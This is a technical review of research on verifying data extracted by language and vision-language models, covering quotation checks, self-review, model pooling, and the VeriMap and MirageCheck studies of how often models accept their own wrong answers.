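Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026) plan to use such a check at scale in *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a protocol with no results yet. They want to search health records for people who should be examined for the syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. Patients wait 22 years on average for a diagnosis.

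In this design, a model marks each relevant symptom or finding in the note, and a program discards any marked passage that does not appear word for word in the original. In separate steps, the model labels each finding as present, absent or hypothetical, dates it and links it to related findings. Constrained decoding limits the model to the permitted labels. If a note rules out liver fibrosis, the term would still pass the quotation test, and the system would depend on the model to label the finding absent.

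Arvan and colleagues will count discarded passages as hallucinations and report wrong labels on correctly quoted text separately. This is useful because the program removes every invented passage, so the final data would have a low hallucination rate even if many labels were wrong. But the fisheries result suggests that some of the discarded passages will be real text with altered spacing or punctuation.

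### Real quotations that support too little

Current models rarely invent quotations, so the verbatim test is easier to pass and less informative. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a verbatim quotation to every factual claim. A program checked the wording, allowing for small formatting differences, and a language model judged whether the quotations supported the claim. The table shows six of the models.

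| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the program's check, but some did not fully support their claims. Nearly all of these gave partial support. In one case, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quotation covered only the aspirin and the dose, not the 12th week. A second model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read and found full support for enough of these claims to raise the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. Most of the failures therefore came from the choice of quotation.

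This was question answering, where a claim usually contains more details than one extracted field. The gap should be smaller for a single date or price. It may be just as large for a field that combines a drug, its dose and its starting date, but giving each detail its own field and quotation would avoid the problem.

### Self-review and pooling on 58 trial reports

Checking quotations does nothing for values the model never returned, and in trial reports omissions are the more common error. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, extracted data from 58 reports of randomised trials on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. Omissions made up 87.8% of all errors. The team ran GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 in April 2025 and first released the results as a preprint that July. They compared four methods:

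- A general prompt asked for each value, a confidence level and the section of the report it came from.
- In self-review, the same model received its first answer and the report again, and had to look for errors and explain each change.
- In pooling, Gemini merged the three models' first answers without seeing the report. It kept a value on which two models agreed. If all three differed, it took the one with the highest stated confidence or, failing that, the most complete one.
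- Customised prompts named the outcomes that the particular review needed, such as bone density at the hip.

The table gives precision, then recall, for the first three methods. "Quality" means the design features, such as blinding, that reviewers use to judge the risk of bias.

| Model and method | Statistical results | Quality | Study information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, first answer | 85.6%, 21.4% | 86.6%, 73.0% | 77.0%, 52.1% |
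| GPT-4o-mini, self-review | 85.4%, 23.1% | 87.8%, 74.4% | 76.4%, 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, first answer | 91.1%, 44.5% | 91.4%, 70.2% | 87.0%, 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, self-review | 90.5%, 44.1% | 92.8%, 73.9% | 86.4%, 64.6% |
| Grok-3, first answer | 93.9%, 38.9% | 93.6%, 76.0% | 91.3%, 75.4% |
| Grok-3, self-review | 92.8%, 46.4% | 93.3%, 76.3% | 93.1%, 75.6% |
| All three, pooled | 90.6%, 43.0% | 92.7%, 75.9% | 88.7%, 70.5% |

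Self-review changed little on average, raising recall by 1.8 percentage points and precision by 0.1. The only large gain was in Grok-3's recall on statistical results.

Pooling raised recall by an average of 5.9 points and precision by 2.0, compared with the average of the three models, one of which was much weaker than the others. Li and colleagues call pooling the more reliable of the two methods, but Grok-3's first answers were more precise than the pooled ones on all three kinds of data, and had lower recall only on statistical results. After self-review, Grok-3 beat the pool on both measures for all three kinds of data, so a reviewer who already knew it was the best of the three models would have gained nothing by adding the other two.

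The merge also lost correct values. In each column, pooled recall is lower than that of the best single first answer, even though the pool included that answer. The majority rule may be part of the reason, because two models that leave a field blank could outvote one that found the value. Li and colleagues don't explain how the merge treated blanks.

Customised prompts improved extraction more than either method. They raised Gemini's recall on statistical results from 44.5% to 76.0% and its precision from 91.1% to 95.2%. Across all models and data types, recall rose by an average of 14.8 points and precision fell by an average of 0.8.

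The benchmark can't measure how well any method removes fabricated values, because it labels every wrong value as hallucinated, including misreadings such as a control group of 32 patients instead of 17. The model that assigned the labels had only the extracted value and the answer key, so it couldn't check whether a wrong value came from somewhere in the report.

### Self-review in later studies

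Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, counted fabrications separately. They ran GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 on 36 sepsis studies. Asking each model to find problems in its answer and improve it raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points on background details such as patient characteristics.

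With self-review, Gemini's accuracy on outcomes such as deaths rose from 27.8% to 63.0%, because its first answers had left out most of the values. But in the first of three sessions, GPT-4o's errors rose from 77 to 91 and Claude's from 31 to 47, out of 208 values, because both models left out more values. Only five of the roughly 250 outcome errors under the original prompt were fabrications, so self-review had few to remove. Self-review also took about two to three times as long.

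Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, tested six newer open-weight models on 90 papers about growing two crops together. A single direct prompt did best on average, with an adjusted F1 of 0.577, ahead of a multi-agent system and a two-step method in which the model first tagged the relevant evidence and then built its records from the tagged text. If the model fails to tag a value, the second step may never recover it, whereas the evidence step in the method of Gero and colleagues comes after extraction and only tests items already on the list.

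The direct prompt may lead partly because it produced output more reliably, rather than because its output was more accurate. It produced records for 78% of the papers, compared with 73% for the two-step method and 65% for the agents, and missing output counted as empty. In pilot runs, Lu and colleagues also tried Reflexion, in which a model reviews its earlier mistakes before trying again. The model didn't reliably avoid those mistakes even when the prompt described them. They give no figures for the pilots, so self-review on current models still hasn't been measured well for this kind of work.

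### Pooling newer models

Pooling two models adds less as the models improve. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, compared the two models on 384 fields from eight orthopaedic studies. Both were fully correct on 315 fields (82.0%). According to the abstract, at least one model was correct on 365 fields (95.1%), but the counts in the results table add up to only 339 (88.3%).

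By the same counts, GPT-5.2 alone was fully correct on 328 fields (85.4%). Even a judge who always chose the better of the two answers would therefore have gained only 3 points. The models gave the same, at least partly correct answer on 342 fields, but 27 of those answers were incomplete. On another 15 fields, both models were wrong.

Results from *EviStreams* (2026), a tool for extracting data for medical reviews, also suggest that the leading models now perform similarly. Gemini, GPT and Claude models scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on studies of oral cancer, and between 0.83 and 0.85 on studies of ibuprofen. Scores varied more by subject than by model, though models with similar averages can make different errors.

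Running one model several times can still help if its answers vary a lot. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, ran seven models five times each on 18 papers about how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. The table compares a model's average run with a majority vote, which counts a value as correct if at least three of the five runs got it right.

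| Model | Average of five runs | Majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 87.8% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 85.6% | 87.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.5% | 89.0% |

Kimi K2.6 gained most because one of its runs reached 95.2% and the other four about 79%. Across all models, 19.2% of values were right in some runs and wrong in others, and these are the values a vote can correct. Another 4.4% were wrong in all five runs, so repetition would not have flagged them. The scores cover only the values in the answer key, but the models also returned 1.9 to 3.6 extra entries for each expected one. These were mostly real data that didn't answer the question, and a researcher would have to sort them out by hand.

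Comparing different models also helped find mistakes in the answer key. Where almost all the models contradicted the key, Romanov and colleagues rechecked the papers and found errors that included a wrong conversion factor and magnesium concentrations attached to the wrong measurements. They corrected these before scoring, but the corrected key still contains any human error that the models repeated.

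## When vision-language models check their own answers: the VeriMap audit

A firm that extracts values from page images can also ask the VLM to check them against the image. Suppose an invoice total is 1,480.00, but the 8 is unclear and the model reads it as a 3. When asked "Is 1,430.00 the total on this invoice?", the model has to read the same digit again. It may read it correctly this time, or it may repeat the error and confirm the wrong total.

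### Precision after a check

Let $a$ be the share of values that are correct before the check, $t$ the share of correct values the check accepts, and $f$ the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong values it accepts). The precision of the accepted values is then

$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

Suppose the VLM gets 90% of 1,000 values right and the check accepts 95% of the correct ones. If the check accepts 71% of the wrong ones, the firm keeps 855 correct values and 71 wrong ones, a precision of 92.3%. With a false acceptance rate of 20%, it keeps the same 855 correct values but only 20 wrong ones, a precision of 97.7%. Both checks reject 45 correct values, but the first removes 29 wrong ones and the second removes 80.

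A check multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong values by $t/f$. In the example, this ratio starts at 9 and rises to about 12 with the first check and 43 with the second. If a check accepts correct and wrong values at the same rate, $t/f$ is 1 and precision stays the same, however many values the check rejects.

### Six models checking medical answers

The 71% in the example comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and is the average for VLMs checking their own answers to questions about medical images. The paper's audit, VeriMap, covers five datasets and six open-weight VLMs with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the models are specialised in medicine. The questions ask, for example, which organ an image shows, where a finding is or what disease is present.

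Each model first answered a question about an image. In a new conversation, it then received the same image and question with its own answer, labelled only as a proposed answer. It had to reply "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT" with a short explanation. A language model checked the original answers against the answer key, and a human expert agreed with its judgments on 98 of 100 answers.

On average across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the VLMs accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of their verdicts were mistaken. The published scores imply that they accepted about 81% of their correct answers, so $t/f$, the ratio of the two acceptance rates, was only about 1.15. In a sample of 6,000 answers, about 41% were correct before filtering. At these average rates, keeping only the accepted answers would raise the share of correct answers to about 45%.

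The strictest model, Phi-4-Multimodal, accepted 46% of its wrong answers but only 64% of its correct ones. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 92% of its wrong answers.

### A preference for their own errors

Jin and colleagues had all six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling them which model had produced each answer, to test whether the models were lenient towards wrong answers in general or only towards their own. This gave 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was overall and how convincing each model's errors were.

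A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. If a model accepts half of the comparable errors from other models, it would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

Models may simply favour answers phrased in their own style. In a second test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, they also favoured their own correct answers. On average, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but it ranged from 26 points stronger for Gemma 4 to 7 points weaker for Phi-4. So a general preference for their own answers probably explains part of the effect but not all of it. A different model should therefore be a better checker, although separately trained models also share many errors.

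Phi-4 also often accepted contradictory answers. Jin and colleagues took 68 yes-or-no questions where it had accepted one answer and asked it to check the opposite answer. It accepted both answers for 63 of the questions.

### A different image, or a second attempt

One possible explanation is that the models rely too little on the image. To test this, Jin and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset and repeated the check. The models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before (784 of 1,055) and 80% of the correct ones (970 of 1,218). The verdicts therefore depended somewhat on the image, but not in a way that separated right answers from wrong ones. The test doesn't prove that the models mostly ignored the image, because a similar image may show the same finding.

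Directing the models to the right part of the image didn't reliably help either. On 194 answers for which the dataset marks the relevant region, drawing a box around that region lowered acceptance by 7.6 points for wrong answers and 6.4 points for correct ones. Cropping the image to the region lowered acceptance more for correct answers (23.8 points) than for wrong ones (13.7 points).

The other explanation is that seeing a proposed answer biases the model towards it. One way to avoid this is to hide the answer, have the model solve the question again and compare the two results. But when the first answer was wrong, the second repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. By a stricter count, only 125 of 1,503 wrong answers (8.3%) became correct on the second attempt.

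### MirageCheck on one answer

Jin and colleagues then designed MirageCheck, which has the model test a specific visual difference instead of judging the whole answer again. It applies only to answers that the plain check has accepted. Suppose the model was asked whether a lesion lies in the left or right half of an image and wrongly answered "left". The model first answers again without seeing its earlier answer, and this time says "right". Three steps follow, all using the same model in new conversations.

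1. Contrast: the model receives both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as "How far is the centre of the lesion from the left edge, as a share of the image's width?"
2. Measure: the model receives the image and this question but neither answer. It replies "about 70%".
3. Bind: the model receives this measurement and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It chooses "right", so the software rejects the original answer.

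The second answer only helps determine what to measure and doesn't count as a vote. The published description is unclear about what happens when the second answer matches the first, as it usually did for wrong answers. This matters because on one dataset, PMC-VQA, a simpler check rejected every accepted answer that the model failed to repeat, and MirageCheck removed far more wrong answers. MirageCheck must therefore either reject many answers that the model would repeat or obtain its second answer in some other way.

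### What MirageCheck gains and loses

The closest competitor was SGV, a method from *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025). In the version used here, the model writes down what it finds in the image before it sees the proposed answer. The table shows averages for the six models. The last column applies the formula to a firm whose values are 90% correct before the check.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Precision from a 90% start |
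|---|---|---|---|
| Plain check | 71% | 81% | 91.2% |
| Second attempt with the answer hidden | 90% | 94% | 90.4% |
| SGV | 59% | 74% | 91.8% |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 64% | 92.8% |

These figures are averages of the results by model. Averaging the results by dataset should give the same figures, but it gives false acceptance rates of 72.9% for the plain check and 39.5% for MirageCheck.

MirageCheck separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other checks, but on PMC-VQA it rejected 31.4% of correct answers, compared with 14.8% for the plain check. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. With 1,000 medical answers, 41% of them correct, MirageCheck would remove about 154 more wrong answers than the plain check and lose about 70 more correct ones. With 1,000 values that are 90% correct, it would remove about 26 more wrong values and lose about 152 more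 correct ones, unless a person reviewed the rejected values.

MirageCheck needed an average of 9.17 model requests per answer, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain its results. On a subset of answers from two datasets, a majority vote over nine plain checks accepted 76% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, MirageCheck accepted fewer wrong answers than the plain check but was no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

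Repeating the check and letting the model revise its answers didn't help. After five rounds with the plain check, accuracy had fallen from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it was 41.3%, so the better check prevented the loss but barely raised accuracy. The models were prompted for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict, which may have led them to change some correct answers.

### Checking for objects that aren't there

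Checks have worked better on object hallucination, in which a VLM reports an object that isn't in the picture. *R-CoV* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a check based on image regions. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 reported a handbag that wasn't in the photograph. When prompted for the handbag's position, the model returned the coordinates of a hand. The software drew a red box at those coordinates and had the model describe the region three times, using a prompt that didn't mention a handbag. None of the descriptions mentioned one, so the software removed the handbag from the answer.

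In the main tests, the model described each region seven times, and the software removed an object only if none of the descriptions mentioned it. With this lenient rule, the check raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 87.0% to 91.6% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. A stricter threshold rejected so many real objects that the gain disappeared. Cropping the image to the region instead of drawing a box around it lowered accuracy to 83.9%, below the result with no check.

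The newer Qwen2.5-VL gained less on POPE, rising from 86.2% to 88.0%. The effect on captions was larger. The share of captions that mentioned at least one nonexistent object fell from 52% to 30% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 42% to 30% for Qwen2.5-VL. The F1 for the objects mentioned rose slightly, so the captions didn't improve merely by naming fewer objects. By default, GPT-3.5 handled the text-only steps, but LLaVA-1.5 still reached 89.9% on POPE when it did every step itself.

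In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to check its own answers as it writes them. Their method, REVERSE, fine-tunes the model on 1.3 million examples in which special tokens mark phrases as supported or unsupported by the image. During generation, the software monitors the probability of the "unsupported" token. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the software returns to the last supported phrase and the model tries again.

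With LLaVA-1.5, REVERSE reduced the share of captions that mentioned a nonexistent object from 50.0% to 37.0%. Its strictest setting reduced this share to 13.6%, but on another captioning test the same setting cut the share of real objects that the captions mentioned from 51.0% to 26.9%. The model avoided many false statements by describing much less, and an extraction system that did the same would leave out many values that are in the document.

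### When checking pays: 37 text models

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested verification on text-only problems, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine problem sets included mathematics, Sudoku, general knowledge and graduate-level science. The paper measured "verifier gain", which is precision after the check minus accuracy before it. In the invoice example, the gain is 2.3 points when the false acceptance rate is 71% and 7.7 points when it is 20%.

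This measure assumes that the system discards each rejected answer and generates new ones until the check accepts one. With up to ten attempts, the measure predicted the actual improvement well. A firm that deletes rejected values without retrying would get the same precision but fewer values.

Models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers and least when they checked their own. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were similar, which fits VeriMap's finding about models' own errors. More accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and gained no more from self-checking. One likely reason is that newer models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to find. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2%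 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions that depend on knowledge. A completed Sudoku is hard to produce but easy to check, because the checker only has to look for repeated digits. But a model generally has to know a fact already to check it, and then it would probably have answered correctly.

### Why ChatExtract's questions worked better

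When asked ChatExtract's yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 accepted about 89% of the correct values and 7% of the false ones, which more than doubled its precision. That gives a $t/f$ of about 13, compared with 1.15 in VeriMap. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause of this difference, but the kind of error probably matters most.

Nearly all of GPT-4's false values came from passages that contained no value to extract. To reject one, GPT-4 only had to read a sentence or two and find no such value, so checking was easier than extraction. In VeriMap, the model had already answered a direct question about the image, and checking that answer meant recognising the same organ or disease again. The region-based method avoids some of this repetition, because describing the area around a hand is a different task from saying whether there is a handbag.

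The invoice could have both kinds of error. An invented due date resembles the false values in ChatExtract, since the model can search the page for a due date and find none. A total misread as 1,430.00 resembles the errors in VeriMap, because the check depends on the digit the model already misread. I therefore expect a yes-or-no question to remove more fabrications than misreadings, though these experiments don't compare the two on the same documents.

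The evidence is also easier to interpret in some tasks than in others. ChatExtract repeats a short passage with every question, while a medical image may require training to understand. Jin and colleagues tested five VLMs on medical and general images and found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on the general images. A clearly printed invoice is probably closer to a general image, but a faint scan may not be.

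Question wording has a smaller effect. ChatExtract warns the model that the extracted data may be wrong, while VeriMap's prompt is neutral. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B check its answers with five differently worded prompts and try again after each rejection. Its final accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% on general images and from 55.0% to 57.0% on images of tables, and no wording was best on every test. Having the model write its own checking questions first didn't help, and accuracy on tables fell from 53.7% with one such question to 51.4% with three.

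The answers a model is allowed to give can also matter. When Andrade and colleagues had a VLM judge whether software agents had completed tasks on websites, it accepted 64% of the failures when it could answer only "success" or "failure", and 53% when it could also answer "partial success". This 11-point difference is substantial, but much smaller than the one between ChatExtract's 7% and VeriMap's 71%.

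Small models may also fail to use evidence they have. In a further test by Jin and colleagues, five VLMs checked statements that a marked region was left of, right of, above or below an image's centre. Even when the prompt supplied the coordinate needed to judge the statement, only 60% of the readable verdicts were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. ChatExtract used GPT-4, a far more capable model that would probably have made few such mistakes.

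### Stronger models and documents

Stronger models seem to be better at checking, at least when they check other systems' work. Andrade and colleagues gave models the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 attempts by software agents to complete website and desktop tasks. The table shows what the models accepted with a plain check and with SGV, in which the model first describes what success would look like.

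| Model | Successes accepted, plain → SGV | Failures accepted, plain → SGV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 60% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 45% → 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 36% → 22% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 22% → 13% |

GPT-5's plain check has a $t/f$ of about 3.9. On a firm's values, the same rates would raise precision from 90% to about 97%. These models are from 2025, so current ones may well do better. But GPT-5 was judging other models' attempts, so these figures don't reflect any tendency to accept its own errors.

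That preference may vary among large models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their own and other models' solutions to hard maths problems. Gemini had the most trouble finding errors in its own solutions, and GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's. GPT-5 was more reliable than Gemini at criticising its own work.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight text models of 3 to 120 billion parameters check their own reasoning, and found that checking didn't consistently improve with size. Over repeated rounds of checking and correction, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of correct ones, which gives a $t/f$ of about 3.1. By contrast, when Zhu and colleagues used a separate VLM as the checker, larger versions of it generally gave better final accuracy, including on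 images of tables.

Two studies of business documents asked models to state their confidence in each extracted value, a task related to but different from a yes-or-no check. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 extracted fields from receipts using OCR text. It got 49.0% of the values right, but the model's stated confidence separated correct values from incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.845.

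Confidence was less informative when VLMs read page images. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. The models' stated confidence had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.74. Measuring agreement across five answers from the same model was no better, because many of its errors were the same every time. The documents and models differ from those in the receipt study, so the use of page images may not explain the lower scores.

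A trained classifier did much better by using evidence from outside the model. It compared each value with a separate transcription, checked whether the value was where that field usually appears on similar pages, and tested whether net amount and tax added up to the total. This raised the AUC to between 0.91 and 0.99. When at most 10% of accepted values could be wrong, the system could accept 0.1% to 7.0% of fields without human review using the models' own confidence signals, and 49% to 72% using the classifier and a second VLM.
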